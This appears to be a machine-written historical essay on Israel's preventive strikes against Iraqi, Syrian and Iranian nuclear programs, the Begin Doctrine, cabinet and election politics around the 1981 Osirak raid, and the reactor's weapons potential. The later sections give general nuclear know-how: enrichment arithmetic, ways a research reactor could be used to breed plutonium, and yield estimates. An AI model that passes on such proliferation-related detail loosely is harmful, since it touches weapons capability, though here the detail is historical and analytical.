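# Israeli preventive strikes on Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian nuclear programs and their domestic politics

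## What preventive strikes are, and the Begin Doctrine

Since 1981 Israel has attacked the nuclear programs of three enemy states: Iraq, Syria and Iran. Other governments have mostly relied on treaties, inspections and sanctions to keep countries from building nuclear weapons. Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, describes military action as the exception, and Israel as the state that has mostly resorted to it. The record so far:

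- 7 June 1981: eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, weeks before its expected start-up.
- 6 September 2007: Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor at al-Kibar, in eastern Syria.
- 13 June 2025: Israel attacked nuclear sites, missile sites and military commanders across Iran.
- February 2026: Israel joined the United States in a wider war on Iran.

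Elected politicians decided on each attack. The prime minister had to win the support of other ministers, hear out generals and intelligence chiefs, and answer to voters afterwards. In 1981, the election came only three weeks after the raid on Iraq. Israeli leaders have often justified these decisions by the principle now known as the Begin Doctrine, which Prime Minister Menachem Begin announced after that raid.

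### Preventive or pre-emptive

A pre-emptive strike hits an enemy that the attacker believes is about to attack. A preventive strike aims to stop a danger that the attacker expects later, before the other side has the capability. International lawyers have traditionally tolerated only pre-emption, and only in narrow circumstances. Their test goes back to the *Caroline* affair, an Anglo-American dispute of 1837. *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor*, by Spector and Cohen, summarises the test as allowing a state to strike first only when an attack is imminent and nothing but force can prevent it. Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the usual example of a pre-emptive strike. According to *Attack*, a Time magazine report on the Osirak raid, the Security Council did not condemn the 1967 attack because there was evidence of Egypt's aggressive intentions.

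The Osirak raid fails this test by Israel's own dates. Israel's official announcement of the raid, sent to the Security Council in its *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), gave the reactor's start-up date as the beginning of either July or September. A bomb would have taken much longer. Begin told reporters that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, would have had three to five bombs within two to four years. *Time* reported estimates of one year from Israeli intelligence and ten from nuclear regulators, and found almost no expert who thought this met the accepted definition of imminent danger. One delegate told the Security Council that Israel "was in no way facing an imminent attack".

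Within weeks, Israel stood to lose its chance to bomb the reactor. The government argued that once the reactor was "hot", an attack would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and hurt tens of thousands of residents, so no Israeli government could order one. This is typical preventive reasoning, which holds that a state should act now because acting later will be worse or impossible.

Israel's defenders justified the Osirak raid on grounds that did not depend on how soon Iraq could build a bomb. The Israel Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Israel Foreign Ministry Statement on Suspension of Delivery of U.S. Aircraft* rested the case on the fact that Iraq had declared itself at war with Israel since 1948 and had refused to sign even a cease-fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *A legal defense of the Israeli raid* went further, arguing that a country at war may bomb an enemy's power station because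 it helps the war effort, so Israel did not need to prove that the reactor was producing bombs. If one accepts this, the raid was lawful as one more operation in an old war, whether or not an Iraqi bomb was imminent. But the argument does not show that a bomb was imminent, so the raid was still preventive on the definitions above.

Writers use both "preventive" and "preemptive" for these strikes. Ford's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (2005), a study by a US Air Force officer, calls the raid "preventive", as do Spector and Cohen. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* (1995), an American defence paper, classes the same raid as "preemptive" counter-proliferation. The Bush administration added to the confusion in 2002 when it promised to act "preemptively" even where the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. Monash Lens' *Israel's attack on Iran*, a commentary from June 2025, also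 calls the Israeli strikes pre-emptive, and adds that no other country has attacked an emerging nuclear threat. This is incorrect, because Iranian aircraft bombed Osirak in September 1980 and slightly damaged it.

### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the choice between them largely determines what an attacker has to hit.

On the plutonium route, engineers put uranium into a reactor, where neutrons turn a small part of it into plutonium. They then remove the uranium and chemically separate the plutonium in a reprocessing plant. This was the main worry in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria. Osirak was a research reactor, and Spector and Cohen note that Iraq could have made plutonium there in secret only by placing uranium around the core and removing it between international inspections. The Syrian reactor, by contrast, copied a North Korean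 design whose purpose was to make plutonium for weapons.

On the enrichment route, engineers raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. About seven of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, reaching 60% means removing about 988 of the other 993 atoms, and reaching the 90% that weapon designers prefer means removing only about four more. This is why Iran's stock of 60% uranium caused alarm. Monash Lens, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, put the stock at 408.6 kilograms, enough for nine warheads.

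Osirak involved both the uranium and plutonium routes to a bomb, since Iraq might have diverted its highly enriched fuel. The Christian Science Monitor's *That Israeli raid on the Iraqi reactor* estimated that diversion would have yielded enough uranium for one bomb, and that the French technicians on site would almost certainly have noticed. The Israeli announcement mentioned both uranium and plutonium but did not specify which worried the government more.

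A reactor is a single large building that an air force can target, and a country cannot produce plutonium without one, whatever else it has built. Amos Yadlin, who flew in the 1981 raid and headed military intelligence in 2007, described the problem of timing in *The Begin Doctrine*, a 2018 paper for the Tel Aviv research institute INSS. Early on, an attack is easy to carry out but hard to justify. By the time other countries would accept it, the reactor is radioactive and Israel can no longer attack.

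Engineers can spread an enrichment program's centrifuges over several sites, hide them or bury them. In 2008 Spector and Cohen counted a dozen or so major installations in Iran, including the heavily shielded underground plant at Natanz, against one ground-level reactor in Syria. An enrichment program also has no start-up date that forces a government to choose whether to strike, because its halls don't hold the intensely radioactive waste that builds up in a running reactor. The government has to judge for itself when the program has gone too far, and reasonable people looking at the same intelligence can put that point years apart. Much of the Israeli argument over Iran has been about when that point comes.

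### Who decides

Israel's prime minister heads the government but shares the decision to strike with other ministers. The full cabinet includes all the ministers, and the security cabinet is a committee of senior ministers that decides on military and security matters for the whole government. A government needs the confidence of the Knesset, the 120-seat parliament, to hold office. No party has ever won a majority there, so prime ministers depend on coalition partners who can bring them down. After an election, or after a government falls, the outgoing ministers stay on as a caretaker government until the Knesset approves a new one.

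The army's chief of staff and the heads of Mossad (foreign intelligence), Aman (military intelligence) and Shin Bet (internal security) advise the ministers but have no vote. Because they supply the intelligence and the plans, overruling them is awkward for ministers, especially if the disagreement leaks.

In practice, the circle of decision-makers can be very small. Ford, drawing on the Israeli political scientist Efraim Inbar, describes defence policy as the privilege of a few people with similar military backgrounds, the most important being the defence minister. Begin took over that ministry when Ezer Weizman resigned. Ford thinks this made the Osirak decision much easier to carry through and reduced the dissent that the cabinet heard. Even so, Yadlin reports disagreements among both politicians and officers before the attacks of 1981 and 2007.

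### What Begin announced

The Begin Doctrine is based on a few statements from June 1981. The government's announcement of 8 June ended with a pledge: "Under no circumstances will we allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" for use against Israelis. It promised to defend them "in time, and with all the means at our disposal". Begin repeated the pledge at a press conference the next day and invoked the Holocaust. On 15 June, in a CBS television interview that Spector and Cohen quote, he extended it to his successors, saying that the attack "will be a precedent for every future government in Israel" and that any later prime minister would do the same in similar circumstances.

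Israel acted against its enemies' weapons programs before Begin announced his doctrine in June 1981. Israeli agents targeted Egypt's rocket scientists in the 1960s, and Ford counts seven years of diplomatic, overt and covert efforts to stop the Iraqi program before the raid. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* recounts that in July 1980 Begin called the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, to his home and asked him to pass on an emotional appeal to the Carter administration to stop further shipments of enriched uranium to Iraq. Lewis warned Washington that Israel might soon feel compelled to act alone. The doctrine added a promise that future Israeli governments would also act against such programs.

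That promise commits Israel to stopping any enemy from getting these weapons, using force if necessary before the weapons exist. Begin left almost everything else to whoever held office.

Begin did not specify which states he meant beyond the word "enemy", and later writers have interpreted it differently. Ford applies the doctrine to a neighbouring state, on terms of belligerency with Israel, that builds a threatening reactor. The Center for Israel Education's *June 7, 1981* applies it to any hostile Middle Eastern regime seeking nuclear arms. *Israel's Begin Doctrine*, an article in a US Air Force journal, covers all weapons of mass destruction, though principally nuclear ones, but only regional enemies that intend to destroy Israel. Taken literally, Ford's version would exclude Iran and even Iraq, since neither borders Israel.

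The doctrine is equally vague about how far a program must advance before Israel strikes, because "develop" can cover anything from a building site to a finished warhead. In Syria, Israel struck before the reactor had run. The CIA had found neither a fuel plant nor a reprocessing plant and had only "low confidence" that a weapons program existed. In Iran, Israel watched enrichment continue for nearly two decades before it bombed the plants.

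"All the means" includes sabotage and assassination as well as air strikes. The phrase also does not specify how long Israel should try diplomacy first. In 1981 the foreign ministry claimed to have tried every diplomatic avenue. Spector and Cohen observe that Israel apparently tried none in 2007. In 2025 it attacked three days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman, and Kimball (2025) argues in *The Israeli-U.S. Strikes On Iran* that sabotaging those talks was as much an aim of the attack as any other.

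Begin also did not say whose consent a strike needs, at home or abroad. The 1981 strike surprised the Reagan administration, which held back F-16 deliveries for two months. In 2007 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the Syrian reactor, and Israel bombed it after Bush declined. Before the 2025 strikes on Iran, Benjamin Netanyahu coordinated closely with Donald Trump's administration.

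### Where Israel held back

The Begin Doctrine, under which Israel never allows an enemy such weapons, should also account for the cases where Israel did not strike. Pakistan is the clearest of these. It does not recognise Israel, it built an enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad, in the same years that Iraq built Osirak, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Writers have long reported that Israel and India discussed bombing Kahuta in the early 1980s, though neither government has confirmed it. Israel had good reasons to leave the plant alone. Kahuta is some 3,600 kilometres from Israel, farther than the round trip to Osirak. Washington needed Pakistan for the war against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and Pakistan was arming against India. One can defend the doctrine by saying that Pakistan was never the sort of enemy Begin meant, but then "enemy" means whichever state an Israeli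 government decides to treat as one.

Israel's failure to strike Libya is harder to explain, because Muammar Gaddafi was openly hostile and wanted a bomb. When a reporter asked Begin in June 1981 what Israel would do if Libya got one, he got a laugh, Time reported, by calling both Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi lunatics in Yiddish and leaving Gaddafi for "another time". Mordechai Gur, a former military chief of staff and a member of the opposition Labour party, attacked this sort of humour as a "light-hearted approach" to a grave matter, according to JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*. Libya bought centrifuge parts from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, made little progress with them, and gave the program up in 2003 after secret talks with the United States and Britain. Yadlin cites Libya when he lists the arguments against bombing, which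 are that if a government waits, the major powers may deal with the problem or the hostile regime may change.

Iran fits almost every version of the doctrine, but Israel's air force did not attack the enrichment plants until June 2025. According to Monash Lens, Israel's 2024 strikes on Iran disabled air defences and machines for mixing missile fuel. Israel also used covert sabotage, which can count as one of Begin's "means". Still, Iran kept adding centrifuges and enriching further, and successive Israeli governments put up with this even though they called it intolerable.

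The 2024 attacks in Syria fit the doctrine only in part. After Bashar al-Assad's regime fell, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites, which Monash Lens presents as another application of the Begin Doctrine. According to *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Facilities in Syria* (2025), the purpose was to keep the weapons from extremist groups. Chemical weapons are weapons of mass destruction, but Syria had held them for decades, and Israel left them alone when it destroyed the country's reactor in 2007. Opportunity explains the timing of the 2024 strikes better than the doctrine does, because the regime that had built the arsenal was gone and Syria's air defences had collapsed.

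### A binding policy, or a label

Many Israelis speak of the doctrine as a standing rule. Mark Regev, Netanyahu's former spokesman, writes in the opinion piece *Striking Osirak* that it "dictates" action against an avowed enemy. When Israel admitted in March 2018 to the 2007 raid on Syria, Netanyahu said that its policy of keeping nuclear weapons from its enemies was consistent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel Confirms Syria Reactor Strike*. The best evidence for this view is that a leader from another party also followed the policy. Olmert, who ordered the 2007 strike, led the centrist Kadima, while Begin had founded the right-wing Likud.

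The doctrine's origin is evidence against so firm a reading. Israel had meant to say little about Osirak. *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facilities* (1981), a State Department situation report from the morning after the raid, records that the deputy defence minister told an American diplomat that Israel would wait for questions and then play the attack down, and that Begin would make a statement only if Iraq announced it. Yadlin says that Israel had decided not to claim responsibility, and that Begin dropped this decision, apparently because of the coming election. If Israel had stayed silent, Begin would have had no occasion to proclaim a precedent. In 2007 Olmert's government did stay silent about the strike on Syria's reactor, the most faithful application of the doctrine, and so kept it secret from the public the doctrine was supposed to reassure.

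Yadlin, who took part in both strikes on reactors, calls the doctrine "unofficial". He doubts that it will stay viable against dispersed and hidden centrifuges, and he expects that every future leader will have to weigh the goals, options and risks afresh. A binding rule would not leave that much to each leader's judgment. For that reason, and because of Israel's restraint toward Pakistan and Iran, "label" is the better description. The label still puts some political pressure on leaders, because since 1981 any Israeli prime minister who let an enemy build a bomb would have to explain to voters why he had not done what Begin did.

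## The 1981 raid on Osirak: the cabinet's decision and the election

Begin's ministers voted in October 1980 to destroy Osirak, and Israeli pilots bombed it on 7 June 1981. Between the vote and the raid, the government set and dropped several dates and called an early election, and the opposition leader urged it in writing to abandon the plan. Israelis have argued ever since about how much the election determined the date.

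### Diplomacy in Paris, Rome and Washington

Israel first took its objections to Paris in April 1975, when Foreign Minister Yigal Alon met French leaders who were about to complete the reactor deal with Iraq. Ford lists about a dozen Israeli approaches to French officials between then and January 1981. The most practical request was for France to supply a less enriched fuel. Iraq wanted uranium enriched to at least 93%, which is bomb-grade. French engineers were developing a fuel called Caramel, enriched to between 20 and 30%, which could run a reactor but was far less useful for making a bomb. In July 1977 and January 1978, Israel's ambassador asked France to send Caramel instead. The French replied that the fuel was untested and that Iraq had not ordered it.

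At other meetings the French offered reassurance. Premier Raymond Barre told Foreign Minister Moshe Dayan in 1979 that Saddam Hussein had given up the idea of destroying Israel. In July 1980 the French ambassador told Dayan's successor, Yitzhak Shamir, that an Iraqi nuclear attack would be lunacy because it might kill many thousands of Arabs living among Israel's Jews. That month Shamir also sent a handwritten letter to the foreign minister of Italy, which was supplying laboratories for handling radioactive material, but made no more progress. By then unknown attackers had blown up the reactor's core in a French factory and killed the head of the Iraqi program in a Paris hotel, but this had only delayed the project.

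Israel put more hope in the United States. President Jimmy Carter took office promising to be strict about the spread of nuclear technology, and his administration pressed France to switch to Caramel. In July 1980, however, Carter said publicly that he would not impose his views on nuclear-armed states such as France. Ambassador Samuel Lewis spent the following months trying to keep Begin patient. *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (Lewis 1981), a secret cable sent two days after the raid, recounted the whole exchange for the new administration. When Lewis brought Begin a reassuring American reply in August 1980, Begin answered that Israel did not intend "to rely on promises".

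Lewis and Begin last met on the subject on 17 December. Lewis told Begin that Washington had no hard evidence that Iraq meant to build weapons, but thought that the program went beyond Iraq's apparent needs and would give it the option. American and Israeli experts agreed on how far the Iraqis had got, but differed slightly on when they could explode a device. Begin thanked him and said that he was still deeply worried. Lewis asked Washington for authority to brief Begin every two or three months, but the talks lapsed. Lewis later wrote that the lapse "may have contributed to the unfortunate decision to strike".

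According to Ford, Secretary of State Alexander Haig visited Israel in April 1981 and confirmed that the United States had failed to stop the French and Italians. But Lewis, who addressed his June cable to Haig, suspected that nobody had shown Haig the messages about Begin's warnings. If Haig did discuss the reactor in April, he may not have known that Israel was close to bombing it.

### The ministers' vote

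During 1980 Begin discussed an attack with a committee of ministers responsible for security. According to Time, they met partly because of an intelligence report that Iraq might be able to start making two or three small bombs within a year. Three ministers opposed a raid because it would damage relations with Washington: Yigael Yadin, the deputy prime minister and a former chief of staff; Yosef Burg, the interior minister; and Zevulun Hammer, the education minister. Burg and Hammer came from the National Religious Party, whose votes Begin needed to keep his majority. Shamir and Ariel Sharon, then agriculture minister, supported Begin.

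The opponents had other arguments, which Mark Regev lists in The Jerusalem Post. Israel had signed a peace treaty with Egypt only in 1979 and had not yet finished withdrawing from Sinai, so a raid on an Arab capital could put the treaty at risk. Iraq or its allies might retaliate and start a wider war. The pilots had to cross about 1,000 kilometres of hostile airspace, and some opponents doubted that they would succeed. Even if they did, the opponents argued, the delay would be short because Iraq could build another reactor and protect it better.

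Regev writes that the heads of Mossad and military intelligence also opposed the strike. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, names them as Yitzhak Hofi and Yehoshua Sagi and adds that Yadin threatened to resign. It cites no source, but its account fits Regev's. Neither explains which of the arguments persuaded the two chiefs. Hofi's agency had given Begin reasons for alarm, including a psychological portrait of Saddam as a risk-taker ready to use a bomb early, but Hofi could have accepted that portrait and still thought bombing was a mistake.

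The army's chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, took the other side. Lewis reported that Eitan was pressing Begin hard and had called the Iraqi program the most serious threat Israel faced. Because the security chiefs disagreed, the ministers had no shared professional opinion to accept or overrule.

As defence minister in 1977, Ezer Weizman asked the air force to plan and practise an attack at a range of more than 650 nautical miles. But after resigning in 1980, he lobbied several ministers to stop the raid, according to *The Unofficial Information Network*, a Jewish Telegraphic Agency report on how much former ministers still knew about cabinet secrets.

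On 14 October 1980 Begin told the cabinet that he favoured military action but wanted more talks with the French and the Americans first. Shortly afterwards Israel's ambassador in Washington told him that Iraq now had weapons-grade uranium, which Ford puts at 30 kilograms. Begin called an emergency meeting and asked the ministers to decide in principle to destroy the reactor, as most of the ministerial committee had recommended. They reportedly voted ten to six in favour. In 2021 the Defence Ministry released the government's 1980 decision to plan the operation, along with deliberations about its date, according to Israel Hayom's *40 years after Osirak raid, IDF reveals Ilan Ramon's reservations, rare schematics*.

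The ministers argued at length about whether to attack, and their decision in principle left the date open. Time reported that Begin then took complete personal control of the operation. From that point, he largely decided the date.

### The postponements and Peres's letter

Begin's government set five dates for the strike and cancelled the first, in November 1980, because of the fighting between Iran and Iraq. Lewis suspected that there had been an even earlier plan. On 29 September his embassy reported signs that Israel might use the war as cover for a strike. The next day Iran raided the reactor, frightening off the French and Italian technicians, who did not return until early 1981. Lewis concluded that Israel had been about to attack and had shelved its plan because the reactor could not start without the technicians.

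By then Israel was in an election campaign. The vote had been due in November 1981, but in January the finance minister left the government, and the coalition moved the election forward to 30 June. Begin's party, Likud, had 14% in January polls, against 44% for the opposition Labour party. Labour's leader, Shimon Peres, looked likely to be the next prime minister.

Begin had told Peres about the plan in December 1980. On 10 May 1981 Peres wrote Begin a letter by hand and marked it personal and top secret. Yehuda Avner, an aide to Begin, printed a translation in his memoir of the raid, *When Armageddon loomed*. Peres urged Begin to "desist from this thing". He thought the deadlines in the Israeli estimates were unrealistic, and that an attack intended to prevent a disaster could bring one on. Israel, he wrote, would be left "like a tree in the desert". He added that others agreed with him,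 and that the raid should "certainly not" happen "at the present time under the present circumstances".

Peres later said that the raid had been planned for 10 May, the day François Mitterrand, a Socialist like Peres, won the second round of the French presidential election. If Peres knew the date when he wrote to Begin, someone had leaked it, since Begin could not have told him in December. JTA reported that civil servants and some coalition politicians kept Labour's leaders well informed about the operation. The raid did not take place in May. *Weapons and Warfare* describes pilots waiting in their cockpits on 8 May when a letter reached Begin, but that date is too early if the letter was the one from Peres.

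### 7 June and the quarrel over the letter

By 7 June the ministers had had no say in the raid's date for months. Begin's military secretary, Ephraim Poran, telephoned each of them and asked him to come to the prime minister's home in Jerusalem at five o'clock. Each of the fourteen thought he was the only one invited, Time reported. Avner arrived before them and was in the study when Poran took the call that the aircraft had just left. Avner writes that most of the ministers knew nothing of the operation. Since the cabinet had voted for it in October, he probably means they did not know it was under way. By the time they arrived, the raid could be stopped only by recalling the pilots.

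While they waited, Begin took Peres's letter from his pocket and complained about Peres's nerve. Once Poran confirmed that the reactor was destroyed, Begin telephoned Lewis and then dictated a statement for the cabinet to approve. Avner published this account 25 years later, and its details call for some caution. He writes that the aircraft landed after the call to Lewis, but according to the cable Lewis sent that evening, which the Wilson Center quotes, Begin told him that all the planes had already returned.

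According to Time, Begin's press secretary waited all Sunday evening for permission to release the government's statement, and got it only on Monday, after Jordanian radio had broadcast a garbled report of a joint Israeli and Iranian attack. Begin then said in a radio interview that Peres had written to him advising against the raid. Peres replied that he had objected only to the date, because French technicians had built the reactor and France was voting on 10 May. On Wednesday Begin released the letter. JTA reported that he sent a copy to the chairman of the Knesset's foreign affairs committee and said that nothing in it showed that Peres had objected only to the timing.

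Avner's translation supports Begin on this point, since it doesn't mention France or an election. Peres asked Begin to drop the plan altogether, and put the bad timing last, as an additional reason. However, JTA reported that Peres had written about the French vote and had told Begin that Mitterrand would restrict nuclear exports to Iraq. It also reported that he had used partly coded language because the subject was secret, so "the present circumstances" may have referred to the French election. Even so, the sentence about unrealistic deadlines would apply on any date.

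Labour's alternative was to give Mitterrand time to change what France sold to Iraq. *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* describes this as "wait and see" and adds that Peres believed he had an understanding with Mitterrand. Begin did not trust the French after six years of refusals.

Peres called the publication of a personal letter further proof that Begin was putting votes before the national interest. Labour had already accused the government of timing the raid for political gain, and Chaim Herzog, who ran the party's campaign committee, repeated the charge on television. In mid-June the cabinet secretary accused Labour of spreading "false propaganda" that encouraged other countries to condemn Israel, according to JTA's *Raid on Reactor Heats Up Israel's Election Politics* (1981). The same report said the newspaper *Maariv* had found that military experts had no information about the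 secret underground bomb plant that Begin claimed was the real target.

### The American reaction

The dissenters had worried most about Washington's reaction, and at first it was as bad as they had feared. The raid came three days after Begin had met President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, who then had to deny having known of it. It also interrupted American efforts to calm a dispute over Syrian missiles in Lebanon. President Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary, "I swear I believe Armageddon is near." Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger reportedly said that Begin "must have lost control of his senses". The Jewish Chronicle's *Israel's raid on Osirak* recounts from British files that a British diplomat overheard the remark and reported it home.

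Within days Reagan suspended the delivery of four F-16s. *Thursday June 11, 1981* (1981), a digest of New York Times reports, says he told Arab ambassadors that he appreciated their concern, but promised Israel that there would be no "fundamental re-evaluation" of relations. In the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*, the historians Giordana Pulcini and Or Rabinowitz use declassified papers to show how the policy softened. Weinberger wanted to punish Israel. Haig proposed to condemn it harshly but to "draw the line on punishment", and Reagan approved this on 12 June, according to *The Osirak Air Raid*, from the University of Maryland's Digital Archive. Three days later the national security adviser, Richard Allen, advised Reagan that he did not have to decide whether Israel had broken American law by using the jets, and could treat the matter as political.

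Pulcini and Rabinowitz connect the change partly to Lewis's cable. Once officials understood how often Begin had warned the Carter administration, they could hardly claim that the raid had come without warning. The United States joined a unanimous Security Council vote condemning Israel on 19 June and released the aircraft in August.

Yadin, Burg and Hammer correctly predicted that Washington would be angry but were wrong about how long the anger would last. Egypt did not abandon the peace treaty, and no wider war followed. But Israeli voters could not know this on 30 June, when the aircraft were still on hold and the Security Council had just condemned the raid. Time reported both pride in the pilots and unease about isolation. A Jerusalem café owner told the magazine that the raid had been necessary but that Israel was giving the world reasons to dislike it.

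### What the polls can show

Likud won 48 seats on 30 June and Labour 47, with about 10,000 votes between them. The polls before and after the raid look like this:

| Poll or result | Likud | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| January, reported by Time | 14% | 44% |
| Before the raid, reported by Time | 38% | 33% |
| Just before the raid, reported by JTA | 42 seats | 43 seats |
| After the raid, around 12 June | 46–47 seats | 40 seats |
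| After the raid, ten days before the vote | 49 seats | 37 seats |
| Result, 30 June | 48 seats | 47 seats |

Likud made most of its recovery before the raid. It gained 24 percentage points between January and early June, while a new finance minister cut taxes, consumer spending rose sharply, and Begin took a hard line on the Syrian missiles. *Friday June 12, 1981* (1981), another New York Times digest, mentions that Begin's lead was growing in a series of polls taken before the attack. Ford, by contrast, says Begin was trailing Peres in May, and relies on this to argue that domestic pressure drove the raid.

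The raid's apparent effect on Likud's lead depends on which earlier poll is used for comparison. JTA's *Latest Poll Shows Likud Well Ahead of Labor Party* (1981) put Labour one seat ahead just before the attack and Likud six or seven ahead just after it, a swing of seven or eight seats. The poll in Time gave Likud 38% of the vote and Labour 33%, or about 46 and 40 of the Knesset's 120 seats if votes converted directly into seats. Those are almost exactly the figures in the first poll after the raid, so this comparison shows almost no effect. Neither report describes the samples or the methods, and an error of a few points in either poll would be enough to produce the difference.

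The poll that gave Likud 49 seats to Labour's 37 is even weaker evidence, although the pollsters credited the raid. JTA reported that the polling company, Modiin Ezrachi, had not surveyed the kibbutzim, which usually voted Labour, or Arab citizens, who mostly divided their votes between Labour and the Communists. Some 23% of voters were undecided, up from a few weeks earlier, and many of them had previously supported Labour. On election day Labour won ten more seats than the poll had given it, while Likud won one fewer. This suggests that many of the undecided went back to Labour and that the poll had undercounted Labour from the start. The figures could also mean that the raid moved these voters for a week or two before the effect wore off.

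Regev writes that the raid "undoubtedly" contributed to Begin's re-election. The polling evidence is not enough to establish this, but the result was so close that the raid would have made Likud the larger party if it had persuaded just over 5,000 people to vote Likud instead of Labour. Likud's one-seat lead did not by itself keep Begin in office, because he still needed religious parties to form a government.

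Labour's leaders clearly thought the raid might hurt them. Newspapers reported that Peres wanted to postpone the election by three months. He denied proposing it, and said he had told a party meeting that a delay would be right only if the whole nation supported the attack, which it did not.

### Votes, or fear of a Labour government

People arguing over the date of the raid tend to conflate the accusation that Begin bombed the reactor to win votes with the separate accusation that he hurried because he expected Peres to win and cancel the plan. The election influenced the timing in both cases, but in the second Begin would still have been acting on his view of the threat.

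Begin always denied that he had attacked to win votes, and said he would never have endangered pilots for his party's sake. The dates support him on the raid itself, since the cabinet voted for it and set a first date in 1980, before an early election had been called. The raid was also a bad risk for a party that was level or ahead in the polls. Even Ford, who thinks domestic politics was Begin's main motive, says a failed raid would have ended Begin's chances of staying in office.

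The accusation is more plausible if it is only about choosing June over July. Mordechai Gur, Labour's spokesman on the raid, argued that Begin could have waited until after the election. Even if Likud lost, Begin would have led a caretaker government for several months. Whether Gur was right depends on which of the two start-up dates the Israeli government announced was correct. If the reactor was due to start in September, Begin had two months to spare. If it was due to start in July, he had perhaps one usable date after the vote, 5 July, because the planners wanted to strike on a Sunday to avoid harming the foreign technicians. Lewis thought Begin's narrow window had "credibility" for anyone who accepted that an Iraqi bomb was an unacceptable risk. American and Israeli analysts agreed that the reactor was essentially ready to run once the remaining fuel arrived. Lewis still reported that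 electoral considerations were "not totally absent", and suspected that Begin also wanted to warn Syria.

A caretaker government had the legal power to attack, but a prime minister who had just lost an election would have found it very hard to do so against the known wishes of his successor.

Regev reports that Begin admitted scheduling the raid before polling day because he worried that Peres would shelve it, and *Radical Responses to Radical Regimes* gives the same explanation. Begin had an interest in preferring this motive to the other one, so his admission alone is weak evidence. Peres's letter is better evidence, because Begin learned from it, seven weeks before the election, that the man who might replace him wanted the plan dropped. Peres wrote to stop the raid, but his letter gave Begin a strong reason to carry it out before 30 June. The weakness in this explanation is that Begin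 had most reason to fear losing in the winter, when Likud was 30 points behind, and less by June. But some polls showed the parties one seat apart, so he still could not count on winning.

Begin's conduct after the raid is harder to defend. Israel had planned to stay quiet, and doing so would not have undone the raid. Once Jordanian radio had broken the news, the government had to say something, but it did not have to publish a confidential letter from Peres, the opposition leader, in the middle of a campaign. The letter had no bearing on whether the raid was justified. Begin used it to tell voters that Peres would have left the reactor standing. The reactor's start-up date and fear of a Labour government explain the choice of 7 June well enough, but the wish for votes explains the publicity that followed.

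## Whether Iraq's reactor served a weapons program, and what bombing it changed

The danger of leaving Osirak standing depended on what Iraq could have done with the reactor and whether anyone would have stopped Iraq. Scientists and historians have disagreed about both since 1981, and the Iraqi records that American forces captured in 2003 have settled only part of the disagreement.

### The reactor and its fuel

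Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year. France refused, but in 1975 agreed to sell an Osiris-type research reactor and a much smaller companion (Reiter 2005, *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*). The core of an Osiris reactor sits in an open pool of ordinary water, which slows the neutrons and carries off the heat. The design was rated at 70 megawatts, but the Iraqi version could probably run at only 40.

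The fuel was 93% uranium-235, so it was itself bomb material. IAEA inspectors counted the first and only shipment when it arrived in June 1980. Hans Gruemm, who ran the agency's inspections department, wrote in *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981) that it held about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. That is about half of the 25 kilograms the agency treats as enough for one bomb. Ford's figure of 30 kilograms, which would have been enough, does not fit this count.

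France also took a precaution without telling the Iraqis. According to a declassified State Department cable cited in *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (Daragahi, 2021), a French official told American diplomats in July 1980, on condition of absolute secrecy, that France irradiated the uranium before shipping it, which made it "not usable as a weapons material". "Not usable" is too strong, since a country with the right laboratories can recover the uranium from irradiated fuel, but the radiation makes the fuel much harder to steal and handle. Irradiating the uranium would not have stopped Iraq from producing plutonium in the reactor.

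### How Iraq could have made plutonium

Plutonium forms from uranium-238, and the reactor's fuel contained very little of it, so Iraq would have had to add pieces of natural or depleted uranium to make plutonium. Iraq had the raw material, and suppliers had notified the IAEA of shipments by the end of 1979.

Gruemm's department worked out the arrangement that would produce the most plutonium. Operators would remove the parts that reflect neutrons back into the core, put 15 to 20 uranium pieces among the fuel elements, and then surround the core with a blanket of more uranium. The blanket might need extra cooling equipment that any visitor would see. Estimates of the yield differ greatly. Inspectors count 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, so dividing 8 kilograms by each estimate of yearly output gives the time needed to produce that much. All the figures except Gruemm's come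 from Reiter.

| Estimate | Plutonium a year | Time to 8 kg | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | under 1 kg | 10 to 30 years | Iraq evades every inspection |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 8 years | No blanket around the core |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years | None reported |
| France | 4 kg | 2 years | None reported |
| Israel | 8 kg | 1 year | None reported |
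| CIA, 1983 | 10 kg | 10 months | A blanket that nobody notices |
| Gruemm, 1981 | 8 to 16 kg | 6 to 12 months | Best arrangement, several full loads of fuel a year |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from whether they include a blanket. The CIA's figure is ten times higher with one, although the agency strongly believed that the French or the IAEA would detect it. The high estimates also depend on fuel, and Iraq could not have made a bomb's worth of plutonium without more from France. Running the reactor at 40 megawatts for 300 days would use about 15 kilograms of uranium-235, at roughly 1.25 grams per megawatt-day, and Iraq had fewer than 12 kilograms. At the rate in the Israeli estimate, 8 kilograms of plutonium for every 15 of uranium-235, burning all of Iraq's fuel would yield about 6 kilograms of plutonium, which is short of the threshold. In practice the reactor would stop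 long before it had burned all its fuel, and the yield might be half that.

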